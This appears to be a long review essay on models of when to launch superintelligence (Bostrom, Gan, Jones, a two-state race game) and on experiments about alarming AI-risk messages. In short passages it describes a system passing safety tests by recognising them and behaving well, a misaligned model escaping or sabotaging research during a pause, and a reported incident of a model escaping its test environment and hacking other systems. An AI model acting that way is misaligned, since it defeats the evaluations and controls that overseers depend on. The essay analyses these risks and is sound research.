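With m = 0.025, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

- If k = 2, so that risk falls by 86% a year, the best wait is about 1.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 1%.
- If k = 0.1, so that risk falls by about 10% a year, the best wait is about 9.2 years, and the risk at launch is 20%.
- If k = 0.02, so that risk falls by about 2% a year, it is best to launch immediately, at a risk of 50%.

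The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress finishes the work soon and slow progress achieves too little to justify waiting long. In this example, the longest wait is about 9.3 years, when risk falls by roughly 8% a year. At k = 0.02, progress is too slow: the first year of waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, a loss of 1.25 points.

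The assumption that only people alive now matter makes hopeless safety research a reason to hurry. These people will all die eventually if nobody launches advanced AI, so even a poor chance of survival is better for them than none.

Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live before the launch, but this makes little difference. His later refinements matter more. He adds discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, and allows life after a successful launch to be better than life now. He also accounts for risk aversion by making each extra year worth less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50%, with each refinement added to the ones before it.

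| Yearly fall in risk | Counting years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life after launch twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

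The refinements barely matter if safety research cuts the risk by half or more each year, but if it makes little progress, they can change the answer from "now" to "never" and back. Discounting at 3% a year has a large effect because it makes 1,400 years worth only about 33 and 40 years worth about 18, which lowers the 97% limit to about 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

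The risk aversion in the model is fairly mild. Bostrom takes it from studies in health economics, and it implies that a person would accept the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining years by about 2.6. Many people would presumably still refuse. Those studies asked about ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to a life of several centuries is a guess.

Even with risk aversion, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch date in the model comes when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%.

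### Why the model favours speed first and a pause later

The model so far assumes that risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall much faster once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study the system itself rather than only its weaker predecessors, and perhaps get its help. He assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

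On these assumptions, the first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. If such a system existed today and progress slowed to 5% a year after those 16 months, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, and 16 months for a starting risk of 20% or 50%. For a starting risk of 80% or more, it would be a little over six years.

The reason for hurrying before the system exists is that a year of delay leads to the same number of deaths whenever it comes, but improves safety more once there is a system. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, and risk would fall by 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best course in the model is to build it at once if they could, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. With a starting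 risk of 80%, it is to take the full five years and then wait another 2.2.

The recommended pauses of four months, 16 months and just over six years depend heavily on the assumed schedule, since they end exactly when he assumes safety progress slows down. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, an idea that resembles Amodei's reason for not slowing down in 2023. But nobody knows whether the burst of safety progress would last four months or four years, or whether it would happen at all.

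The strategy also assumes that the system is harmless while developers wait. In the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, but a misaligned system might escape or sabotage research while its developers are still studying it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) allows for this by separating two kinds of danger. One builds up for as long as a dangerous model is running, and the other comes from each step to a stronger model. A pause stops only the second kind. Gan studies a plan that reverses Bostrom's order: the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Safety research might be more productive later, but a disaster could happen before then.

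Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous for other reasons once such a system is close, for example because weaker AI helps people make weapons. If the ordinary death rate doubled at that point, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 16 months to under seven.

### Adding safety tests

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining chance of causing a catastrophe.

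Such a test is good at separating terrible systems from reasonable ones. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. But a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

With testing, the best time to launch depends on the results, coming sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to about 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. Testing increases the expected value in every scenario, but always by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

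The tests are optimistic in that a system could pass every time, however dangerous it was, by recognising each test and behaving well until it ended. As Bostrom points out, the rule is also useless if developers launch regardless of the results.

### Who counts, and who decides

The most common objection is that the model leaves out future generations, counting human extinction as the deaths of about eight billion people and no further loss. Bostrom states this limitation at the start and leaves the wider question for later work. In 2003 he had reached a different conclusion, showing that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction and future people counted.

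In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argued that philosophers can usefully work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that governments do plan for people not yet born, as when they bury nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right, and the difference greatly affects the model's results.

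As a check, one reader proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months. Allowing the 10% sacrifice extends the wait to almost eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

In a simpler 2021 model by Binder, only humanity's survival matters. As Bostrom describes it, the model weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The equation is the same as in the simplified example, except that m is now the yearly chance of extinction from other causes instead of the ordinary death rate. If that chance is 0.1%, k is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is about 39 years and the risk at launch is about 1%. In the earlier example, which considered only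 people alive today, the best wait was 9.2 years and the risk at launch was 20%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by thirty years on how long to wait, because one gives priority to people alive today and the other to humanity's survival.

Another objection to the 97% figure starts from Bostrom's remark that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that would die. The formula therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. A critic argued that almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is worse because it would most likely leave nobody to carry on.

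Bostrom replied that a launch isn't acceptable just because the calculation shows it would raise life expectancy. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the numbers match, and that some people care about how unequal the result would be. These replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is acceptable. The same comparison applies to his more cautious models, where the figure is often around 20%.

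In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, which is a plausible guess.

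Consent is hard to arrange because people's interests conflict. In the simplified example with k = 0.1, someone with ten years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, at 50% risk, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait about 12.5 years. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. So a majority that chose to wait would also be imposing a risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. Delay therefore needs a justification too, although this doesn't justify launching without asking anyone.

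Bostrom thinks the wishes people have for one another roughly cancel out. Grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out the wish that humanity should continue at all, which has nothing obvious to cancel it out.

Other readers complained that the model gives too little weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence. The model does include a case in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a capable system exists, but it has no estimate of how likely this is. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause in that case grows from 16 months to more than six years, or to about 15 years if people also discount the future at only 1.5%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

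### Growth against extinction

According to Bostrom, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones models how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, becoming 50 times richer could justify a one-off extinction risk of up to about 39%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, even unlimited wealth could justify a risk of at most about 14%.

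In Jones's model, the planner would tolerate much more risk if AI also helped people live longer. Extra income is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, and it can't replace extra years of life. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that large medical gains could make a dangerous AI worth running, and both results depend on AI delivering those gains. Jones's basic model doesn't allow the AI to become safer over time, so it can't show when a pause for safety research would be worthwhile.

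### How a badly run pause does harm

In these models, one planner has complete control over when advanced AI arrives. Bostrom accepts that nobody has such control, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Many of Bostrom's fears about a real pause concern bad timing. If a pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners called for a pause, failed to get it and no disaster followed, the public might stop listening to them. A pause could also outlast its purpose, because the people in charge and their successors would probably be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

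Other dangers depend on who stops. A pause might hand the lead to less careful developers or push work into military programmes exempt from the rules. Companies might spend effort on paperwork that makes nobody safer, and countries might accuse each other of cheating. Campaigning for a pause could also polarise opinion or prompt AI companies to unite in playing down the risk.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these are, and his formulas don't include them. Several apply mainly to a long or global ban. He also thinks a failed campaign could do some good, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

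He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up part of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, and in his model the best wait is often more than a year. A pause that long would probably need an agreement between rivals, including rival states.

### When rival states would choose to pause

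Critics of a moratorium often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. If they are right, a state that cares only about its own interests won't pause and will expect its rival not to either.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Most of them are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

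In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states lose C. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning.

Each number in the table is the average result for one state, calculated with their formulas for two evenly matched states in a fairly predictable, winner-take-all contest. Under these conditions, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

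| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| This state pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, so that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 instead of 0.50) or races (0.28 instead of 0.06). When C is 5, a state does better by matching its rival. Both do best if both pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

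A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

where s is 0.85, the chance that a winner that raced stays in control, and L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. B measures how much racing helps, and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

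For the evenly matched states in the table, where W is 1 and σ is 0.1, these limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. They fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7, which might happen if the winner shared the benefits. They fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if σ doubles, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

A clear lead creates a different problem, in which the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both paused, with W and σ as in the table. Once C reaches about 1.4, that state will pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. But the rival will keep racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, so subversion occurs between those values. It is a serious objection to a pause by the leading country alone.

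These situations need different policies. Where the obstacle is a lack of trust, reliable inspections might be enough, because each side already wants to pause if it knows the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if cheating also brings a penalty. A leader facing subversion might need to offer its rival a share of the benefits, or make it harder for the rival to catch up.

The model is too favourable to a moratorium because it assumes that when both states pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. That is closer to two states developing AI with complete care than to two states agreeing not to build it. A real moratorium might deny both states the benefits for decades, and if the model included that loss, C would have to be higher for them to pause. The model also lets each state choose only once, although a real race would unfold over years.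 Roussel and colleagues expect a stable pause to be harder with more countries.

They argue that leaders increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence concerns scientists and the public rather than the people who would decide. It also omits the change in mood by the Paris summit in February 2025. They admit that competition still dominates, so their claim that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume is more hopeful than proven.

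### Which inputs anyone can measure

Official statistics give the ordinary death rate quite accurately. Researchers can ask people how they value future years and how much risk they would take, although choosing whose answers to use is a moral decision. Analysts can roughly estimate one country's lead over another by comparing their models and computing power.

The most important inputs are much harder to estimate. The starting risk of catastrophe, the length of life after a successful launch and the size of the winner's advantage are all matters of expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of researchers. Their model also uses this number to determine how much faster a racing state moves, but they have no evidence that the two are related.

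The speed of safety progress may be the most important unknown, since it could change the best wait in the simplified example from zero to nine years. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and works out what this means for a government that wants to make two promises. The first is to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling close to the 1% in the AI Futures Project's example. The second is to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up.

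In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, and gets all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 months in total. Development would normally take 18 months, and the second promise allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months for the research. The government therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

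Gan's plan to do safety research first works if productivity is a little above that minimum. The plan takes advantage of growing computing power. A company that starts development a year late has four times as many chips, so it can keep to its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use others for more safety research. In the scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two.

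Better evidence would reduce the loss to customers. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the company could spend only 7.5 months on safety first, and customers would lose about 4% over five years. Developers could begin to collect such evidence by recording how often models fail a fixed set of tests before and after a known amount of safety work. They would still have to estimate how much a fall in test failures reduces the chance of catastrophe.

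## Experiments on what alarming messages do

Under Gan's plan, the public would go two years without the benefits of AI services so that safety research could come first. An elected government could hardly sustain that without voters' support, and many campaigners try to persuade voters by warning that AI could kill everyone. Critics say such warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes, or frighten them into giving up. Researchers can partly test both claims with experiments.

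A message can change people's belief in the risk, their support for regulation, their support for a pause, and their willingness to act. It often changes some of these without changing the others. Someone can become more frightened of AI without wanting a new law, or want a pause without being willing to spend an evening campaigning for one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

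The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms is weakest when it is about what the public worries about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading them, people were still much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity.

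In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that warnings about the distant future don't necessarily make people less alert to today's problems. A few headlines might also have less effect than years of coverage.

A bigger limitation is that a person can fear extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, whereas legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. Many people who make the distraction claim are talking about this time and money. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing ones.

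Swoboda and colleagues break this broader version of the claim into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for the future. These effects support the claim only if they are real, result from talk of extinction, and detract from work on present harms.

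The evidence for the first supposed effect doesn't establish causation. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the boom and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. The executives did sign the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics, philanthropists and others who don't share their financial interests. These are good reasons to call the distraction claim unproven, but they don't show that it is false.

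The policy record from 2023, when public attention to extinction rose sharply, mostly counts against the claim. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights, among other subjects. The best evidence for the claim is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to those wider harms. That is a reasonable way to plan one summit, but it would be a poor reason to give those harms so little room at every summit.

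Funding for work on present harms doesn't seem to have disappeared either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Nobody has tested how extinction warnings affect the money and time that funders and legislators give to problems such as bias and privacy. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, so grants for work on bias could have risen and still been smaller than they would have been with less talk of extinction. One way to test the effect on legislators would be to brief some legislative offices on extinction and others on an unrelated subject, then record how much time each spent on bias or privacy.

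### Frightening and hopeful versions of the same warning

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, studied the tone of a warning in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and a control group did not. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The experiment is unusually useful because it covered all four outcomes.

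| Outcome | What Johanna asked | Which articles had an effect | What seemed to drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | How high the risk is on a scale of 1 to 7, and how likely a catastrophe is within 5 and 10 years | The fear article had the largest effect, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one | Fearful feelings, partly offset because readers found the fear article less credible |
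| Support for regulation | Whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates medicines | All three raised support by similar amounts, with the hopeful one slightly ahead | Belief that regulation would work, a credible article, and fear |
| Support for a pause | Whether to pause some AI development for six months | The fear article had the largest effect | Fearful feelings raised support and hopeful feelings lowered it |
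| Willingness to act | Whether people intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them | The fear and hope articles both had a small effect | Strong feelings of either kind |

The fear article cut the share of people who called the risk of extinction "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level, and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. That is a large change for one article, though the great majority of readers still gave answers between those extremes.

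The last column of the table is less reliable than the others. Johanna assigned the articles at random but could not assign feelings, so people who felt afraid may have differed in other ways from people who didn't. Johanna also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the three articles could explain the results. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

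Even so, the results for regulation fit an older theory about fear. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a frightening message first judge the threat, meaning how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious enough, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People deal with the danger when threat and efficacy are both high, but if efficacy is low, they deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

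A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung is therefore more likely to quit if the packet also has a helpline number. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it may similarly have made regulation look more worthwhile by describing ways to reduce the danger.

The evidence that doom-laden messages backfire is weak. People who think they do often have something like Witte's second case in mind. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, covering about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who got the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of those who didn't. Messages that also told people what they could do had a larger effect, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

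Many of those studies were about health, where an individual can often do something useful alone, such as getting a vaccine, but no individual can stop a company from training an AI model. Efficacy is probably much lower for AI, so fear may have less effect there than it did on average in those studies.

### Which dangers people would act on

Campaigners must also choose which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to move them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or writing to a politician. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to involve the public in debates about AI risk.

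The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method stops people from rating everything as important, a common problem in surveys.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

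The test by Trippenbach and colleagues ranked six themes but had no group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any theme made people more willing to act. Even the lowest-ranked theme may have done so. The ranking is therefore not enough to support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

They offer three explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could improve explosively within a few years feels unreal. And they engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

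The first explanation fits the results badly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill huge numbers of people, but that theme did better than inequality, which doesn't remind anyone of death. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time had raised the weapons theme's score. Messages about children also did well, even though people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died after becoming attached to chatbots. The third explanation seems more plausible, since most people can picture a bomb or a grieving parent much more easily than a machine taking control of the world.

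Small differences in wording may matter as much as the theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. With only three messages per theme, a better-written warning about extinction might have ranked in the middle. Ranking first may not mean much in practice either. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely thought of politics as the answer and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

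Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has since run a larger randomised trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a 2025 funding proposal, its director Nadel argued that the AI safety movement suffers from a "mobilization gap". Polls show widespread concern, but few people join campaigns or put pressure on politicians. Nadel proposed testing how descriptions of different harms affect what people say they would do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition.

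In the March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38, while human extinction came last with 14. These scores are presumably relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of readers took action. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

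Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to other people, especially those they felt responsible for.

Extinction came last in both studies despite the different countries and methods, so that result is fairly convincing. Which message works best is less clear. Jobs came first in the American test but were well behind the environment in the British one, and the American test had no environmental theme. Campaigners would need to test messages in the country where they plan to use them.

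A more concrete message might help even when the subject is a catastrophe. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, ranging from biased facial recognition to the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, and the researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. Such a story would be easier to write about a chemical attack than about human extinction.

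### Why fear can help a pause without producing activists

In the Oxford experiment, fear raised support for a pause, but extinction, presumably the most frightening subject, was the least effective at getting people to act. Part of the explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. Johanna compared people who had read a frightening article about AI catastrophe with people who had read a hopeful one or none at all, while the other two studies compared extinction with rival causes. A warning about extinction can be more effective than no warning but still less effective than a warning about pollution.

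Supporting a pause is also much easier than campaigning for one. Survey respondents need only give an opinion on a ready-made solution, so those who find the danger grave enough can simply say yes. Most people would want some reason to think a letter to a politician could help before spending an evening writing it. In Witte's terms, campaigning takes more confidence in one's own ability to make a difference. One person can do very little about the threat of extinction, but a resident can help to stop a much smaller threat, such as a data centre planned for the edge of town, by going to the council meeting.

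Anger may explain some of the rest. People can be angry with a company that pollutes a river or harms a child, but a future accident has no victims yet and no obvious culprit. The Swaddle's *Anger about climate change is actually productive, says research* describes a similar split in a survey of about 2,000 adults in Norway. Fear and guilt were better predictors of support for climate policies, while anger was the best predictor of activism.

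That doesn't mean campaigners should try to make people angry. Activists may be angry because of what they have learned while campaigning, and *Engaging through enraging* notes only limited evidence that anger about the climate causes action. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, 2025) found that posts expressing outrage spread petitions further but did not bring in more signatures. Leach told PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* that this was surprising because getting attention is normally a reliable way to collect signatures.

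Messages that mix emotions might work better. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports a test of 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 American adults. The messages and exercises that most increased climate advocacy aroused both negative feelings, such as anger or guilt, and positive ones, such as hope or pride. This is roughly what Witte's theory predicts, if hope reflects a belief that action can succeed. But in the Oxford experiment the mixed article didn't come first on any of the four outcomes, so adding a hopeful ending to a frightening article may not be enough.

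All these results are averages, but a few thousand committed people can lobby politicians and organise protests even if their message moves almost no one else. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of extinction moved today's AI safety campaigners to act, and suggest that these campaigners are psychologically unusual. If so, talking about extinction could be a good way to recruit activists but a poor way to build a mass movement.

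### What happens when someone argues back

In public debate, people who hear a warning about AI usually also hear someone disagree with it. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, describes an informal test of how people respond in that situation. About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, including a control, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

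In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and people were much more likely to lower their estimate than to raise it. Without the counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise it. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* puts the average increase at 1.3%. The estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or chose from a set of ranges, which suggests that many had no settled view to begin with.

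Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing dismissal. A brief reason for doubt more than cancelled out a brief reason for alarm, which should worry campaigners who test their messages without any opposition. In a comment on the post, one of the people who wrote the arguments called the reversal embarrassing and proposed following each counterargument with a reply, hoping this would cancel out the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave only the effect of the argument itself.

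A Harvard event in March 2026 came close to testing what an alarming message does. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience questioned him for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after.

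Respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People who already knew a lot about the subject changed their views least.

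| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed their views more because the arguments were new to them, or because they were less able to judge a confident speaker. The figure for experts comes from only two people who changed their minds.

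This is weak evidence that the event persuaded people. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. People may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous survey. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator, also wrote the paper, so they were assessing their own event. The survey didn't ask about regulation, a pause or political action, so it can't show whether a higher estimate changed what anyone wanted to do.

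### Company heads and a real incident

Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one from expert opinion was the least effective. Campaigners often point out that the people who build AI are afraid of it, but this seems to persuade fewer people than they might expect. The most effective arguments were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or change that comes too fast.

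*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes a similar problem among American conservatives. Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show which parts they liked. The messages moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophes, and then to possible laws.

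In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who might have dismissed future dangers as scaremongering now took them seriously.

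It makes sense that an event would be more convincing than a warning from someone who sells the product. People can suspect a chief executive of exaggerating to make the technology sound powerful, but that suspicion doesn't explain away a break-in. Still, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" in its summary but gives no scores or number of participants.

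Internet searches offer some independent support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

If people need a real incident before they believe in a danger, public support for slowing down will tend to come after one, which may be too late. Smaller failures, such as a model breaking out of a test, are therefore useful evidence for the public as well as for researchers, if companies disclose them.

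However, support for regulation may not have to wait. In July, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the general idea of more regulation because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that governments would enforce them competently, which is an example of Witte's efficacy problem.

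None of the six policies was a pause, so this doesn't show that people would support slowing AI down without being afraid of it. The Oxford experiment suggests they might not, since fear had a clearer effect on support for a pause than on support for a regulator. A few of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, an objection to acting alone that also follows from the race models. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

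### From answers to actions

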